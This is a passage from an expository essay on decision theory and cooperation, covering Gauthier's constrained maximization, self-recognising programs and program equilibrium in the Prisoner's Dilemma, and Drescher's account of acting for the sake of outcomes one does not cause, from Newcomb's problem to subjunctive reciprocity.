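Gauthier replied by applying the test of rationality to dispositions instead of individual acts. A disposition is rational if people who have it can expect to do at least as well as they would with any other. An act is rational if it expresses a rational disposition, even when a different act would have benefited the agent more. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the argument in two steps, first that it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition, and second that once you have it, it is rational to act morally towards people who share it. Someone who planned to defect at the last moment would not really have the disposition, and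 translucent people would have trouble hiding that.

This explains why people benefit from being disposed to cooperate, but not why an act is rational whenever the disposition behind it is. In other cases that inference looks doubtful. A firm disposition to retaliate against a nuclear attack may make a country safer by deterring attackers. But if an attack comes anyway and retaliating would only kill more people, it is hard to believe that retaliating is rational just because the disposition was. Causal decision theorists make the same distinction in Newcomb's problem when they approve of cultivating a disposition to take one box but not of taking one box.

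Beckmann puts the point as a dilemma. If the disposition binds you, you have no choice when it is time to act. Game theorists already knew that players who can bind themselves can cooperate, so Gauthier would have escaped the Prisoner's Dilemma by changing the game. If the disposition doesn't bind you, you can still defect and would gain by it. By cooperating, you would knowingly fail to maximise, as the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin had also objected.

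The dilemma is serious for a theory of what people should choose at the moment of acting, but it matters much less to someone designing a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes conditional strategies as more convincing when the task is designing agents to play well against a variety of opponents. The designer makes one choice before the game and the program then follows its instructions, so nobody has to explain why it doesn't switch to a different choice during play.

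### Programs that recognise themselves

In an unpublished 1984 article, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions", the economist R. P. McAfee showed that a program can recognise a copy of itself, and applied this to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Howard reached the same result independently, and learned of McAfee's article only when his own 1988 paper was about to go to print. He started from Binmore's suggestion to study games between players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number encodes a complete program, so each player could read how the other worked.

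Howard also cited Hofstadter's June 1983 column as a recent statement of the symmetry argument. He wanted to model that argument without getting into free will or backwards causation, so he replaced the two rational players with programs and did not assume they were rational.

In his imaginary tournament, every program plays every other once and receives its opponent's program as data. A program could try to predict its opponent's move by simulating it, but if both programs do this, they loop forever. If the dominance argument is right, there is no point in knowing the opponent's move anyway.

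Howard then described MIRROR, a program that does better than constant defection. It cooperates if its opponent is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Suppose the tournament has five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each defector gets 1 from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR gets 2 from each of four games against its copies and 1 from each of five games against defectors, for a total of 13. In Gauthier's terms, q is zero, because MIRROR never mistakes a defector for a copy. Even in a large population, two copies of MIRROR would be enough to outscore the defectors.

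To recognise itself in an opponent, a program seems to need a complete copy of its own text, which would have to contain another complete copy, and so on. Howard avoided this with a standard device from mathematical logic. His program is a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the opponent's program begins with the quoted text and then repeats that text in quotation marks. The program uses one quotation to check both halves of its opponent, so it never needs a copy of the whole. Howard printed a 37-line version in BASIC.

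One objection is that two identical programs are really one player, as Beckmann said of twins who must make the same move. Howard answered that the programs could compare only their Prisoner's Dilemma subroutines and differ in everything else. He also noted that it would be easy to write two programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other but not with copies of themselves. P and Q would recognise each other without being alike, although someone would have to write them as a pair.

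Simulation can work too, if one program has a faster computer. Howard imagined a strategy he called TAT-FOR-TAT, in which a fast program always has time to work out what a slower one will do, and then makes the same move. The slow program effectively faces Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, and it does best to cooperate. Brams's version left it unclear where the predictions would come from, but here the fast program can make them because it has a listing of the slower program and enough time to run it.

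### Danielson's reciprocal cooperators

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson sided with Gauthier and tested the idea by building "moral robots". They did better than amoral competitors in a tournament of games that included the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Danielson's agents are programs that may allow other programs to read and run them.

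Gauthier's idea is hard to turn into a program. Two programs that cooperate if the other player would cooperate in response, and defect otherwise, may loop forever when they meet. Danielson constructed an approximation that cooperates with itself, although it can't play against every possible program.

He preferred a stricter rule, reciprocal cooperation, which adds a second condition: the other player must also be one who would defect if you did. The approximate versions of the two rules get the same payoffs except against a player who always cooperates:

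| Your rule | Against one who always cooperates | Against one who always defects | Against your own copy | Against the other rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximization | R | P | R | R |
| Reciprocal cooperation | T | P | R | R |

There is a case for a moral robot exploiting those who always cooperate, though it seems an odd thing to do. In a population of unconditional cooperators and constrained maximizers, both do equally well, so nothing stops the unconditional cooperators from growing in number, and a defector who then arrived would find plenty of victims. Reciprocal cooperators would keep the number of unconditional cooperators down by exploiting them.

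The stricter rule is also the one that fits trade. In the apple and charity example, a reciprocal cooperator would keep the apple if the donor would give anyway, while a constrained maximizer would leave it.

### Program equilibrium

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave the idea its name and a general theory. Each player submits a program to a shared computer, which can treat a program both as instructions to carry out and as a text to compare with other texts. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit this program, where P1 and P2 stand for the texts of the two players' programs:

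```
IF P1 = P2
    THEN cooperate
    ELSE defect
```

Suppose the other player in a prisoner's dilemma has submitted a program that cooperates if your program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If you submit the same text, both programs cooperate and you get R. If you submit anything else, the other program defects, and you get P if your program defects and S if it cooperates. Both are less than R, so you can't gain by changing your program, and neither can the other player. Tennenholtz called a set of programs with this property a program equilibrium. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players' moves are programs.

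A program that always defects is not a dominant choice, because changing your program can change the other program's move. A causal decision theorist can therefore submit the cooperative program without violating their own theory.

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because if the other player submits a program that always defects, nothing you submit will get you more than P. Tennenholtz's program does as well as constant defection against an opponent that ignores its text, and better if the other player has submitted the same text.

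The programs cooperate only if their texts are exactly the same. If the other player writes the first line as "IF P2 = P1", the comparison always gives the same answer, but the texts differ, so both programs defect and each player gets P. An extra space would have the same effect. Howard had already noticed that someone could copy his program, add a few spaces and produce a new type that cooperates only with its own kind. He remarked that people also divide themselves into groups over minute differences.

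Later writers treated this as the main weakness of the approach. In *Program equilibrium* (2011), Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credited Howard with introducing the concept and considered comparing texts too strict a test, because many different texts can define the same program. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) calls the exact-copy equilibrium fragile. Nakayama extended Howard's self-recognising program to also recognise programs similar to itself, which allows a wider class of programs to cooperate. Such extensions are limited because no program can decide in every case whether two other programs always behave alike.

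It is unclear whether Tennenholtz meant J. V. Howard, who wrote the 1988 paper, when he said that "Howard and Danielson" had discussed conditional moves. He referred readers to the Stanford Encyclopedia's section on transparency, which in 2008 discussed both J. V. Howard and Nigel Howard, the developer of metagame theory.

### Settling the terms

Tennenholtz also proved a much more general result. In any game, each player has a threat point, which is the lowest payoff that the others can hold them to. If a combination of strategies, including random ones, gives every player at least their threat point, some program equilibrium will produce it. The programs check whether everyone has submitted the same text. If so, each carries out its player's part of the combination. If one player's text is different, the other programs hold that player to their threat point.

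The same program can assign different roles to different players, because it can refer to the position of the player using it. This removes a difficulty with superrationality, which works only when the players can make the same move. For example, the program could have one civilization make paperclips and the other look after animals.

The theorem allows too many deals. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player's threat point is 1. Suppose the programs tell the first player always to cooperate and the second to cooperate half the time. The first then gets 1.5 on average and the second gets 4. Both get more than 1, so this is a program equilibrium, and so is the same deal with the roles reversed. The theorem gives the players no reason to choose either deal over full cooperation.

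Gauthier used a principle of minimax relative concession to determine which deals are fair. Each party begins by claiming the most it could get from cooperating without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. It then makes a concession, measured as a fraction of the gain it claimed. The fair deal is the one in which the largest of these fractions is as small as possible.

Suppose the animal lovers can make up to three batches of paperclips and the paperclip lovers can provide at most one round of animal care. As before, each batch or round lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other side's by 10. The animal lovers could claim a gain of 9.9 by asking for a full round of care in return for a tenth of a batch. The paperclip lovers could claim 29.7 by asking for three batches in return for three tenths of a round. The principle selects about 2.4 batches for one round, which gives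 the animal lovers a gain of 7.6 and the paperclip lovers 22.8, each 23% less than they could have claimed.

Both sides could do this calculation without negotiating if they knew each other's options and values, but they would also have to use the same principle. The Nash bargaining solution, for example, selects the full three batches, with gains of 7 and 29. If the civilizations followed different theories of fairness, each might find the other's offer unacceptable. Beckmann reports that Gauthier later conceded to critics such as Binmore that non-cooperative game theory, which does not assume binding agreements, undermines his principle.

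Gauthier also limited the starting point for bargaining. His "Lockean proviso" forbids people to better themselves through interaction that makes someone else worse off, so a party cannot improve its bargaining position by first robbing the other. Two civilizations that have never interacted would satisfy the proviso automatically. The natural starting point for their bargain is what each would have if it ignored the other.

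### Reading requires contact

Two similar players make the same move, but neither is responding to the other. Constrained maximizers and self-recognising programs do respond, because they withhold cooperation from a partner who would not return it. They can also cooperate with partners who differ from them in most respects.

This kind of cooperation depends on a causal channel. Others can read a translucent person's disposition from their face, manner or record. Howard's programs receive their opponents' source code as data, and Tennenholtz's run on the same computer. In each case, if you changed your disposition or program, some sign of the change would reach your partner before they acted. This is why a causal decision theorist can approve of these arrangements, and why the arrangements are not yet acausal trade.

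Two civilizations that cannot exchange signals would have to work out each other's programs by reasoning alone. They could not rely on a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, since they would almost certainly write it differently. TAT-FOR-TAT looks more promising because it needs only a correct forecast of what the other side will do, however different the two programs are. But Howard gave his fast program a complete listing of the slow one and did not consider how it might work without the listing.

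## What did Drescher mean by acting for the sake of something you cannot cause?

Gauthier's people and Howard's programs benefit from being cooperative because the other side gets some sign of what they are like in time to respond. Drescher wanted a reason to cooperate that didn't depend on such a sign. In *Good and Real* (MIT Press, 2006), he argued that it can make sense to act for the sake of a result that your act doesn't cause, even one you already know you have. He repeated the core of the argument in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), a talk at that year's Singularity Summit. Both versions start from the question of what a choice is.

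### Choice machines

As Tom Clark explained in a 2006 review of *Good and Real*, Drescher holds that the universe is deterministic and that past, present and future events are equally real. This raises the question of why anyone should bother to choose if the future already exists.

In the talk, Drescher answered with an imaginary world inside a computer. The program specifies how the world starts and how to calculate everything that happens next, so only one history is possible. An agent in this world stands between some fruit and the edge of a cliff. It works out that it would get the fruit if it went one way and fall if it went the other. It prefers the fruit, so it goes toward the fruit.

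A choice machine examines what would be the case if it took each action it is considering, and then picks one according to its preferences. For Drescher, choosing amounts to no more than this. In a comparison Clark quotes from the book, the agent really does choose, just as a motor really does exert force even if the laws of physics settled in advance that it would.

Choosing isn't futile either. The agent was always going to avoid the cliff, but only because it was going to think about it first. A fatalistic agent, which does nothing because it believes nothing can change what will happen, gets no fruit. Drescher pointed out that anyone who wanted agents to achieve their goals would build them to choose, and that natural selection would favour choosers for the same reason.

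ArtsJournal quotes a speaker who contrasts choice machines with "situation-action machines", which act without choosing. They follow a list of rules such as "in situation X, do A" without understanding why. A situation-action machine could also get the fruit if its list happened to contain the right rule, but it wouldn't have compared the fruit with the cliff.

A causal decision theorist can accept all of this, because going towards the fruit causes the agent to get it. To reach his conclusion about Newcomb's problem, Drescher also had to show that an act can be worth doing for the sake of something it doesn't cause.

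### Crossing the road

A choice machine must correctly work out what would be the case if it took a given action. Drescher calls this the "would be if" or subjunctive relation, and it is easy to get wrong. Clark mentions that the book introduces the subject with the example of safely crossing a street. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed Drescher's ideas in the LessWrong article *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), and in the comments he described the mistake to avoid as believing that hypothetically deciding to cross the road makes it safe.

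Suppose you always look before crossing a road and cross only when nothing is coming, so the road has been clear every time you have crossed. It would be a mistake, and possibly a fatal one, to conclude that the road would be clear if you crossed now and that you therefore needn't look. Your crossings coincided with clear roads because you looked first and seeing a clear road led you to cross, not because crossing makes the road clear.

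Yudkowsky's article quotes Drescher's more abstract version of the mistake. An agent can choose among acts A1, A2 and so on, each worth its number. It considers A7 and correctly values it at 7. Then it considers A6, which is worth 6, but wrongly reasons, "I always choose the best act, and I know that one of them is worth 7. So if I chose A6, it would have to be worth at least 7."

The agent has held the wrong belief fixed. While imagining that it chooses A6, it should keep its belief about what A6 is worth and suspend its belief that it always chooses the best act. Drescher said he meant the example to show that anyone reasoning about "what if" has to specify what to hold fixed, and that different specifications give different kinds of "if". Beckmann raised a similar question about the symmetry argument when he asked which belief a player should give up first.

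*two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes a related trap. If an agent becomes certain that it will stay where it is, then "if I move, something terrible will happen" is true in the logician's sense because the agent won't move. The agent may then stay for that reason, which makes its original certainty correct. The agent in Drescher's virtual world could miss out on the fruit this way without making a false statement.

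### The raised hand

In the talk, Drescher next describes a case where he thinks you really can act for the sake of something you don't cause. Suppose that only one history can follow from any complete state of the universe. Drescher defines a predicate P, which is true of a state if the laws of physics, applied to that state, lead to his right hand being up a billion years later. If, on a whim, he wants P to have been true of the universe a billion years ago, he only has to raise his right hand, or keep it down if he would rather P had been false.

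In Drescher's example, he raises his hand for the sake of a fact about the distant past, which the laws of physics link to his action. He could not reasonably raise his hand without expecting the past state to have been one that leads to this. He doesn't think raising his hand causes anything in the past, because causes come before their effects, and he thinks of causal relations as specifying how the universe computes later states from earlier ones. He also doesn't change the past, since it was only ever one way. He claims to have exactly as much choice about that past fact as about raising his hand, because in a deterministic universe both are unalterable.

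Before Drescher, Michael Dummett asked in papers published in 1954 and 1964 whether it could ever make sense to act to bring about an earlier event.

A commenter on the talk accused Drescher of a modal scope fallacy. If determinism is true, the laws and the earlier state cannot be as they are while the hand stays down, but it doesn't follow that the hand cannot stay down. The commenter thought the main argument survived, and most of it does, because Drescher needs only the link between the hand and P. But the objection weakens his claim that the hand and P are on a par, because a causal decision theorist can say that the position of the hand depends on the choice and the past does not.

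It is still hard to defend ignoring the link. Suppose someone will pay you $100 if P was true for your own hand, and raising it is $1 worth of effort. People who raise their hands end up $99 better off, and people who don't get nothing. Whether you should raise yours depends on what would have been different if you had raised it when in fact you kept it down. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, explains that if the laws are deterministic, standard theories have to reject one of two plausible claims:

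- If you had chosen differently, nothing would have violated the laws of nature.
- If you had chosen differently, the universe would still have begun in the same way.

Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, sets out the same puzzle with an example about an extra blink. If you reject the claim about the laws, then had you raised your hand, the past would have been the same and a small miracle would have raised it. P would still have been false, because the actual laws lead from that past to a lowered hand, and you would have spent $1 for nothing. If you reject the claim about the past, raising your hand would have won you the $100. Drescher rejects the claim about the past but doesn't argue for this in detail. Gallow thinks that both claims are true in the sense that matters, that rejecting either causes trouble for causal decision theory, and that a different account of "would"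 can keep both.

A sceptic could also object that P isn't really about the past. You can settle whether your grandmother was a woman whose grandchild would wear a hat today by putting one on, but you learn nothing interesting about her. Unlike the presence of money in a box, P may be just a roundabout way of describing what your hand is doing now.

### From the hand to the million

Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem connects the money to a predicate like P. A few minutes before you choose, the predictor takes a detailed snapshot of you and your surroundings and simulates them faster than real time. It puts the million in the opaque box only if the simulation shows you taking that box alone. Drescher admitted that this is physically rather implausible, but he thought it was logically possible as long as the simulator doesn't have to simulate itself. The opaque box helps because it stops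 you from learning the simulation's result before you choose.

You take one box for the sake of the million, and Drescher connects the two in two steps:

1. You take only the opaque box if and only if the state in the snapshot was one that leads to your doing so.
2. The state in the snapshot was like that if and only if the million is in the box.

The first step works like the raised-hand example, except that it reaches back minutes instead of a billion years. The second is ordinary causation from the snapshot to the simulation and then to the money. This second step also answers the worry about hats, because the predictor has turned an odd fact about the past into a million dollars. Drescher again denies that your choice causes the result, since the contents of the box are already settled.

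Drescher acknowledged that many people would still say that two-boxing is rational and that the situation is rigged to punish rational people, like an exam that gives marks only for wrong answers. He thought this argument was suspect because, unlike the student taking the exam, you know about the rigging and can take it into account.

The comparison doesn't settle much. A student who knew about the perverse marking should give wrong answers, because those answers would cause the marks. Two-boxers agree that people should respond to rigging when their response affects what they get, but deny that taking one box affects what they get.

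### Both boxes transparent

Drescher then made both boxes transparent. The predictor simulates what you would do if you saw a million dollars in the larger box. If the simulation shows you taking only that box, the predictor puts the million in; otherwise it leaves the box empty. If you then see the million, should you also take the $1,000 in the smaller box?

Drescher argues that you should leave the $1,000 for the sake of a million that you can already see. If you were to take both boxes, he says, the snapshot would have to have been of someone who takes both, and the predictor would have left the larger box empty. He maintains this even though the million is there and can't disappear. He called the conclusion shockingly counter-intuitive and didn't think he could argue for it decisively in a short talk.

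An ordinary evidential decision theorist would disagree with Drescher here. Once you can see the million, its probability is 1 whatever you do, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000. Causal and evidential theorists would both take two boxes, so a good predictor would leave the larger box empty for them. The objection, as stated in a review of the essay collection *Newcomb's Problem*, is that a person who takes one box here is choosing an option she knows for certain is the worst available.

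Drescher argues that people who agree with him do better, because people who disagree would never see the million. With a perfect predictor, nobody who sees the million takes both boxes, so nobody gets the extra $1,000 on top of it.

His argument is weaker if the predictor makes mistakes. Suppose it is right 90% of the time, and that everyone takes the $1,000 if the larger box is empty. People who would leave the $1,000 when they see the million get $900,100 on average, and people who would take it get $101,000. But one in ten of those who would take both boxes finds the million and gets $1,001,000. "If you took both, the million would not be there" is false of these people. The case for leaving the $1,000 then rests on what kind of person does better on average, as Gauthier's did, and it faces the same objection that a good disposition can still lead to a bad act.

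Yudkowsky's article discusses a less artificial example, Parfit's hitchhiker. You are dying of thirst in the desert, and a driver who is good at reading people will take you to the city only if he expects you to pay him $100 when you get there. Once you are in the city, you have already received the ride that the $100 was for. Yudkowsky notes that causal and evidential decision theorists would both refuse to pay, so the driver would leave them in the desert. More people would probably accept that you should pay the driver than that you should leave the $1,000, but that may be because paying him feels like keeping a promise.

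Drescher goes further in one version of Newcomb's problem, which uses two simulations. He argues that you should leave the $1,000 even when you can see that the larger box is empty, for the sake of the million you would have got if a random event had turned out differently. In a simpler case with the same feature, a fair coin decides whether the predictor may fill the larger box. If it may, it does so only for people who would leave the $1,000 if they saw the box empty. Before the toss, being such a person is worth $500,000 on average, and not being one is worth $1,000. Once you have lost the toss, leaving the $1,000 costs you that amount and gains you nothing.

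Drescher thinks you should keep using the probabilities from before the toss. He thinks this is easier to justify if the random event is quantum and every outcome happens in some branch of the universe, as in the interpretation of quantum mechanics he defends in the book. Without those branches, you are acting for the sake of something that never exists anywhere.

### Means to an end, or mere correlation?

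Drescher calls the link in these cases a subjunctive means-end relation. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* (2010), a LessWrong post based on his book, defines it as a relation between your choice and the satisfaction of a goal that your choice does not cause. This definition rules out causation, but it doesn't distinguish the relation from the many useless correlations between acts and things they don't cause.

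The test suggested by his remark about the raised hand is whether you could reasonably do the act, for the reason you are considering, without expecting the result to accompany it.

| Act | Done for the sake of | What links them | Does the link hold if you act because of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing without looking | A clear road | Your habit of looking first | No |
| Raising your hand | P having been true | The laws of physics | Yes |
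| Taking one opaque box | The million inside | A simulation of your decision | Yes |
| Leaving the $1,000 beside a visible million | The million you can see | A simulation of your decision | Yes, if the predictor is perfect |

The link between crossing and clear roads fails as soon as you rely on it, because you have stopped looking. In Newcomb's problem, the link still holds when you rely on it, because the simulation covers your whole line of thought, including any thoughts about the simulation.

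Drescher also thought that people already recognise these links in practice. In a passage that the LessWrong post quotes from his book, he points out that people feel drawn to taking one box even if they end up taking both. He suspected that natural selection had favoured minds that act on means-end relations "without insisting that they be causal". He may be right, but Quattrone and Tversky's students also felt drawn to keeping an arm in cold water for the sake of a healthy heart. If people treat both kinds of link as means to an end, we can't use the feeling to decide which links should be treated that way.

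In the talk, Drescher said the theory in his book "could be seen as a modified evidentialist theory". Like evidential decision theory, it counts results that your act doesn't cause. But it ignores some evidence. For example, your crossing the road may be a sign that the road is clear, but it isn't a means of clearing it. The theory also sometimes counts a link that provides no evidence, as with the transparent boxes, where you already know that the million is there.

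In form, the theory is closer to Stalnaker's, which also uses the probability that an outcome *would* happen if you did the act. But Drescher's "would" can apply to past events, whereas Stalnaker meant his to exclude everything your act doesn't influence. You could therefore also call Drescher's view a causal theory with the requirement of causation removed.

### The smoking gene

In the standard smoking example, which Stern calls Big Tobacco's Dream, a gene accounts for the whole correlation between smoking and cancer, so giving up smoking wouldn't protect you. A theory that recommends taking one box should also explain why you shouldn't give up smoking for the sake of not having the gene.

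Even if determinism is true, the gene in the smoking problem is not like the million in Newcomb's problem. If you smoke, the past must have been one that led to it, but some such pasts include the gene and others don't. The predictor copied your decision, whereas the gene only influences one of the things that go into it.

The tickle defence, which Yudkowsky used in his article, gives a further reason to smoke, since your desire to smoke has already revealed the gene. One commenter replied with a harder case. Suppose everyone wants to smoke, and the gene just makes the desire stronger. You can feel your desire but can't tell whether it is the strong or the weak kind, so you can't infer from it whether you have the gene.

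Suppose half the population has the gene, and 80% of people with it smoke, compared with 40% of people without it. Before you decide, your chance of having the gene is 50%. If you smoke, it is 67%, and if you don't, it is 25%. Your choice is still evidence about the gene, and an evidential decision theorist who feared cancer enough would give up smoking. *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, a blog post about a book by Arif Ahmed, supports the commenter's point. It finds no good reason to think that rational people must know everything about their own desires.

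If you are the only person who gives up smoking in order not to have the gene, the link between giving up and not having it probably doesn't hold for you. The 25% figure comes from people who gave up because they didn't want to smoke very much, and you would be giving up for a different reason. But suppose everyone reasons as you do, and the gene makes the difference by giving some people a desire to smoke strong enough to outweigh their fear of bad news. Then people who give up are less likely to have the gene, even though they all gave up in order not to have it. The link passes the test, because it holds even when people act because of it, but giving up still seems as pointless as before.

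So the test isn't enough. Drescher also has to hold the gene fixed when he considers what would be true if you gave up smoking. Yet in Newcomb's problem he lets the snapshot vary with your choice, even though it is in the past too, so he needs a principle for treating the two differently.

### McCluskey's objection

Peter McCluskey (2009), in a review of *Good and Real*, agreed with Drescher's conclusions but not his reasoning. He described the subjunctive relation as something between causation and correlation, and couldn't see how such a thing could exist. He thought the relation behaved a lot like a causal one. If it was causal, he argued, Drescher should say so, and if it wasn't, he saw no reason to treat it as more than a correlation.

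McCluskey thought that taking one box causes the money to be there, and that Drescher resisted this because he hadn't thought clearly enough about what a choice is. People may make a choice before they notice that it has become irrevocable. If you had in effect already chosen when the predictor took its snapshot, your choice came before the money and could have caused it to be there in the usual way.

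He thought that Drescher came close to this answer when discussing the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. Someone will give you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. By the afternoon, you will already have the money, so you will have no reason to drink the toxin. But if you can foresee that, you can't really intend tonight to drink it. It is natural to think that the important choice happens at midnight.

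McCluskey's approach works less well for the raised hand. Nobody made a choice a billion years ago, so no choice could have come before the past state and caused it. The approach also fits Newcomb's problem poorly if you had never heard of the boxes when the predictor took its snapshot. You already had the character that would lead you to take one box, but most people wouldn't say you had already chosen to.

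The raised hand also suggests a partial answer to McCluskey's objection. The laws of physics allow no exceptions to the link between the hand and P, so the link is stronger than a correlation. It also runs from a later event to an earlier one, so it isn't causation as most people understand it. There is therefore at least one relation between correlation and causation. But this link is perfect by definition, and few others are. McCluskey's question is much harder to answer when a link holds only most of the time, as with a fallible predictor.

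Part of the disagreement is about words. Price and Liu would also call the link causal, because they consider taking one box an effective way to get the million. Drescher, McCluskey, Price and Liu could all recommend the same choices. But calling the link causal doesn't solve Drescher's problem, because we still need a rule that includes the million and excludes the smoking gene.

### The missing theory of "would be if"

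Drescher told his audience that a fully convincing case would need a convincing theory of the "would be if" relation, and that he hadn't presented one. Lewis and the computer scientist Judea Pearl had both produced formal theories of such conditionals, but Drescher doubted that these were necessarily the right ones for making choices. Instead, he offered examples of the answers a successful theory would have to give to avoid leaving us "lamenting our own rationality".

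Drescher's argument depends heavily on that condition, which two-boxers don't accept. They think rational people can do badly when someone deliberately rewards irrationality, and that regretting this is no reason to change your theory. Drescher can use the condition to decide which meaning of "would" to adopt, but he can't then use that meaning to prove to a two-boxer that one-boxing is rational.

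In 2009 Drescher proposed metacircular decision theory, a way for agents to work out for themselves what it should mean to ask what would happen if they did something. The agent considers which facts to leave out when it asks this question. It selects the set that leads to the best outcome, then repeats this until its selection no longer changes. Yudkowsky objected that the agent needs some theory to begin with to judge which outcome is best. An agent that starts as a causal decision theorist at 7 a.m. will decide to take one box whenever the predictor examines it after 7 a.m., because its new policy can affect those predictions. It will still take both boxes whenever the predictor examined it earlier, and it will see no reason to change.

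Yudkowsky proposed a different approach, which he called timeless decision theory. In Pearl's method, you work out what an act would lead to by setting the act to a chosen value, ignoring its usual causes, and recalculating only its effects. Yudkowsky applied this method to the result of the calculation that produces your act, instead of to the act itself. He gave the example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to work out 123 × 456. You can know everything about how they were made and still not know what they will show, but once you see 56,088 on one, you know what is on the other. He argued that a causal diagram can represent this only if it includes the result of the calculation as a separate item on which both displays depend.

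A predictor that simulates you is like the second calculator. Its result depends on the same calculation as your choice, so it varies when you imagine choosing differently. The smoking gene influences the calculation, so it stays fixed, as do the traffic on the road and the value of A6. Drescher lacked this principle, which works even in the harder version of the smoking case. The chance that you have the gene stays at 50% whichever choice you consider, so you may as well smoke. According to Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, the theory recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and gives the causal theorist's answer in Solomon's problem, which resembles the smoking case. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents* describes a later theory of the same kind, functional decision theory, in which you consider what would happen if your decision algorithm produced a different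 choice.

Anyone using the proposal has to identify which things in the world depend on the same calculation as their choice, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that it would be difficult to write a program that could do this. Drescher nevertheless told him that the proposal looked more promising than any other decision theory he knew of, including his own metacircular theory, which he described as hastily specified and "too simpleminded to be correct".

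## What is subjunctive reciprocity, and can it ground ethics?

Drescher wanted to show that you can act for the sake of something you don't cause, so that he could base an ethics on that claim. In chapter 7 of *Good and Real*, "Deriving Ought from Is", he argued that people who care only about their own goals can still have a reason to help others, even if nobody will repay them. He called this subjunctive reciprocity.

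Ordinary reciprocity means returning good in proportion to the good you received, or retaliating in proportion for harm, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reciprocity* (1998). If you help a neighbour move house, she may help you next year because she is grateful, because she may need you again, or because the rest of the street would think badly of her if she refused. In each case, your help is part of what causes hers.

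Subjunctive reciprocity means helping others because, if you would help, people in a matching position would help you, even though your help does not cause theirs. They are not repaying you, and they may have acted before you did. Oesterheld treats the phrase as Drescher's name for superrationality and calls Drescher's chapter on it the most extensive analysis of the idea he knows of.

The two kinds of reciprocity reward different behaviour. Oesterheld points out that in ordinary dealings, convincingly pretending to help brings the same return as real help and takes less effort, while help that nobody notices brings no return. Pretending is useless in subjunctive reciprocity, because if you would only pretend to help, so would the people whose reasoning matches yours, and their pretence does you no good.

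### Ninety-nine dollars each

Drescher began with a Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the *Transcript* of his 2009 talk, the payoffs were as follows, with your own first:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $99, $99 | $0, $100 |
| **You defect** | $100, $0 | $1, $1 |

The players write down their moves at the same time, without communicating, and each cares only about their own expected payoff in this one game. Both are clever enough to find the correct answer, by which Drescher meant the one that maximizes a player's expected payoff. Each knows that the other is this clever, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

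Defecting gets you $1 more whatever the other player does. But if both players reason that way, they get $1 each instead of the $99 each they would have got by cooperating. Drescher thought this reasoning had the same fault as taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because both leave people lamenting their own rationality.

Drescher instead suggested reasoning from the stipulation that you and the other player both solve the problem correctly. If you were to cooperate, cooperating would be what correct solvers do, so the other player would cooperate too. If you were to defect, the other player would defect. You are therefore choosing between $99 and $1, so you should cooperate. Drescher compared this to predicting what someone will get when they add two numbers by adding the numbers yourself. People make such predictions about each other all the time, so he no longer needed a machine that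 simulates the players.

Hofstadter had said much the same, using long division instead of addition. But he had trouble explaining how "if I choose C, everyone will choose C" could be true without sounding like voodoo, and Drescher already had a general account of such sentences. The other player would cooperate if you did, but your cooperating doesn't cause theirs. The million is related to taking one box in the same way. Drescher's account therefore relies less on Hofstadter's claim that reason dictates one answer to everybody, since shared reasoning is only one of the things that can link two events like this, along with the laws of physics and a predictor's simulation.

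Drescher's own warning about what to hold fixed creates a difficulty for his version. The agent in his A6 example went wrong by continuing to believe that it always chose the best act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Drescher asks you to imagine cooperating while still believing that you are a correct solver, and to conclude that correct solvers cooperate. Why is holding on to such a belief a mistake in one case and good reasoning in the other? Beckmann would say that you should give up the belief in your own competence first, and then you can conclude nothing about the other player.

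A defender of Drescher can answer that A6 was worth 6 before the agent started thinking, whereas the other player's move depends on the conclusion of this same reasoning. The argument would be safer if it didn't rely on the reasoning being correct. If both players go through the same reasoning, it leads them to the same move. But this version, like the symmetry argument, requires the players to share their mistakes as well as their competence.

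### Wood for the next person

Drescher conceded that two people in real life are seldom as symmetrical as his players. He thought the argument would still apply widely, because your decision about whether to help one person may match a different person's decision about whether to help you. He added that the person who helps you may never learn what you did, and that you may know you were helped before you decide.

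Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara use the same mountain hut on successive nights and never meet. They are part of a long line of visitors, and each can cut firewood in the morning for whoever comes next. A visitor gains 10 units of utility from finding dry wood and loses 1 from cutting it. Last night Ben burned the wood that Ann had left. Should he now cut some for Cara?

Ordinary reciprocity gives Ben no reason to cut wood. Ann has gone and won't find out what he did, and Cara will never be able to repay him. Gauthier's argument for being a constrained maximizer doesn't give him one either, because it relies on other people being able to see what you are like, and nobody here has seen Ben. He ends up with 10 if he leaves now and 9 if he cuts wood.

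On Drescher's view, Ben should cut the wood. Yesterday morning Ann was in the same position. She had used someone else's wood and could have left without replacing it. If Ben were to leave without cutting any, people in his position, including Ann, would do the same, and he would have had a cold night. So he should cut wood for Cara for the sake of the wood he has already burned.

The case is close to Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes:

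| Transparent boxes | The hut |
|---|---|
| The million you can see | The wood Ben found |
| The $1,000 you could take as well | The work Ben could save himself |
| A simulation of your decision | Ann's reasoning about the same decision |
| Leaving the $1,000 | Cutting wood for Cara |

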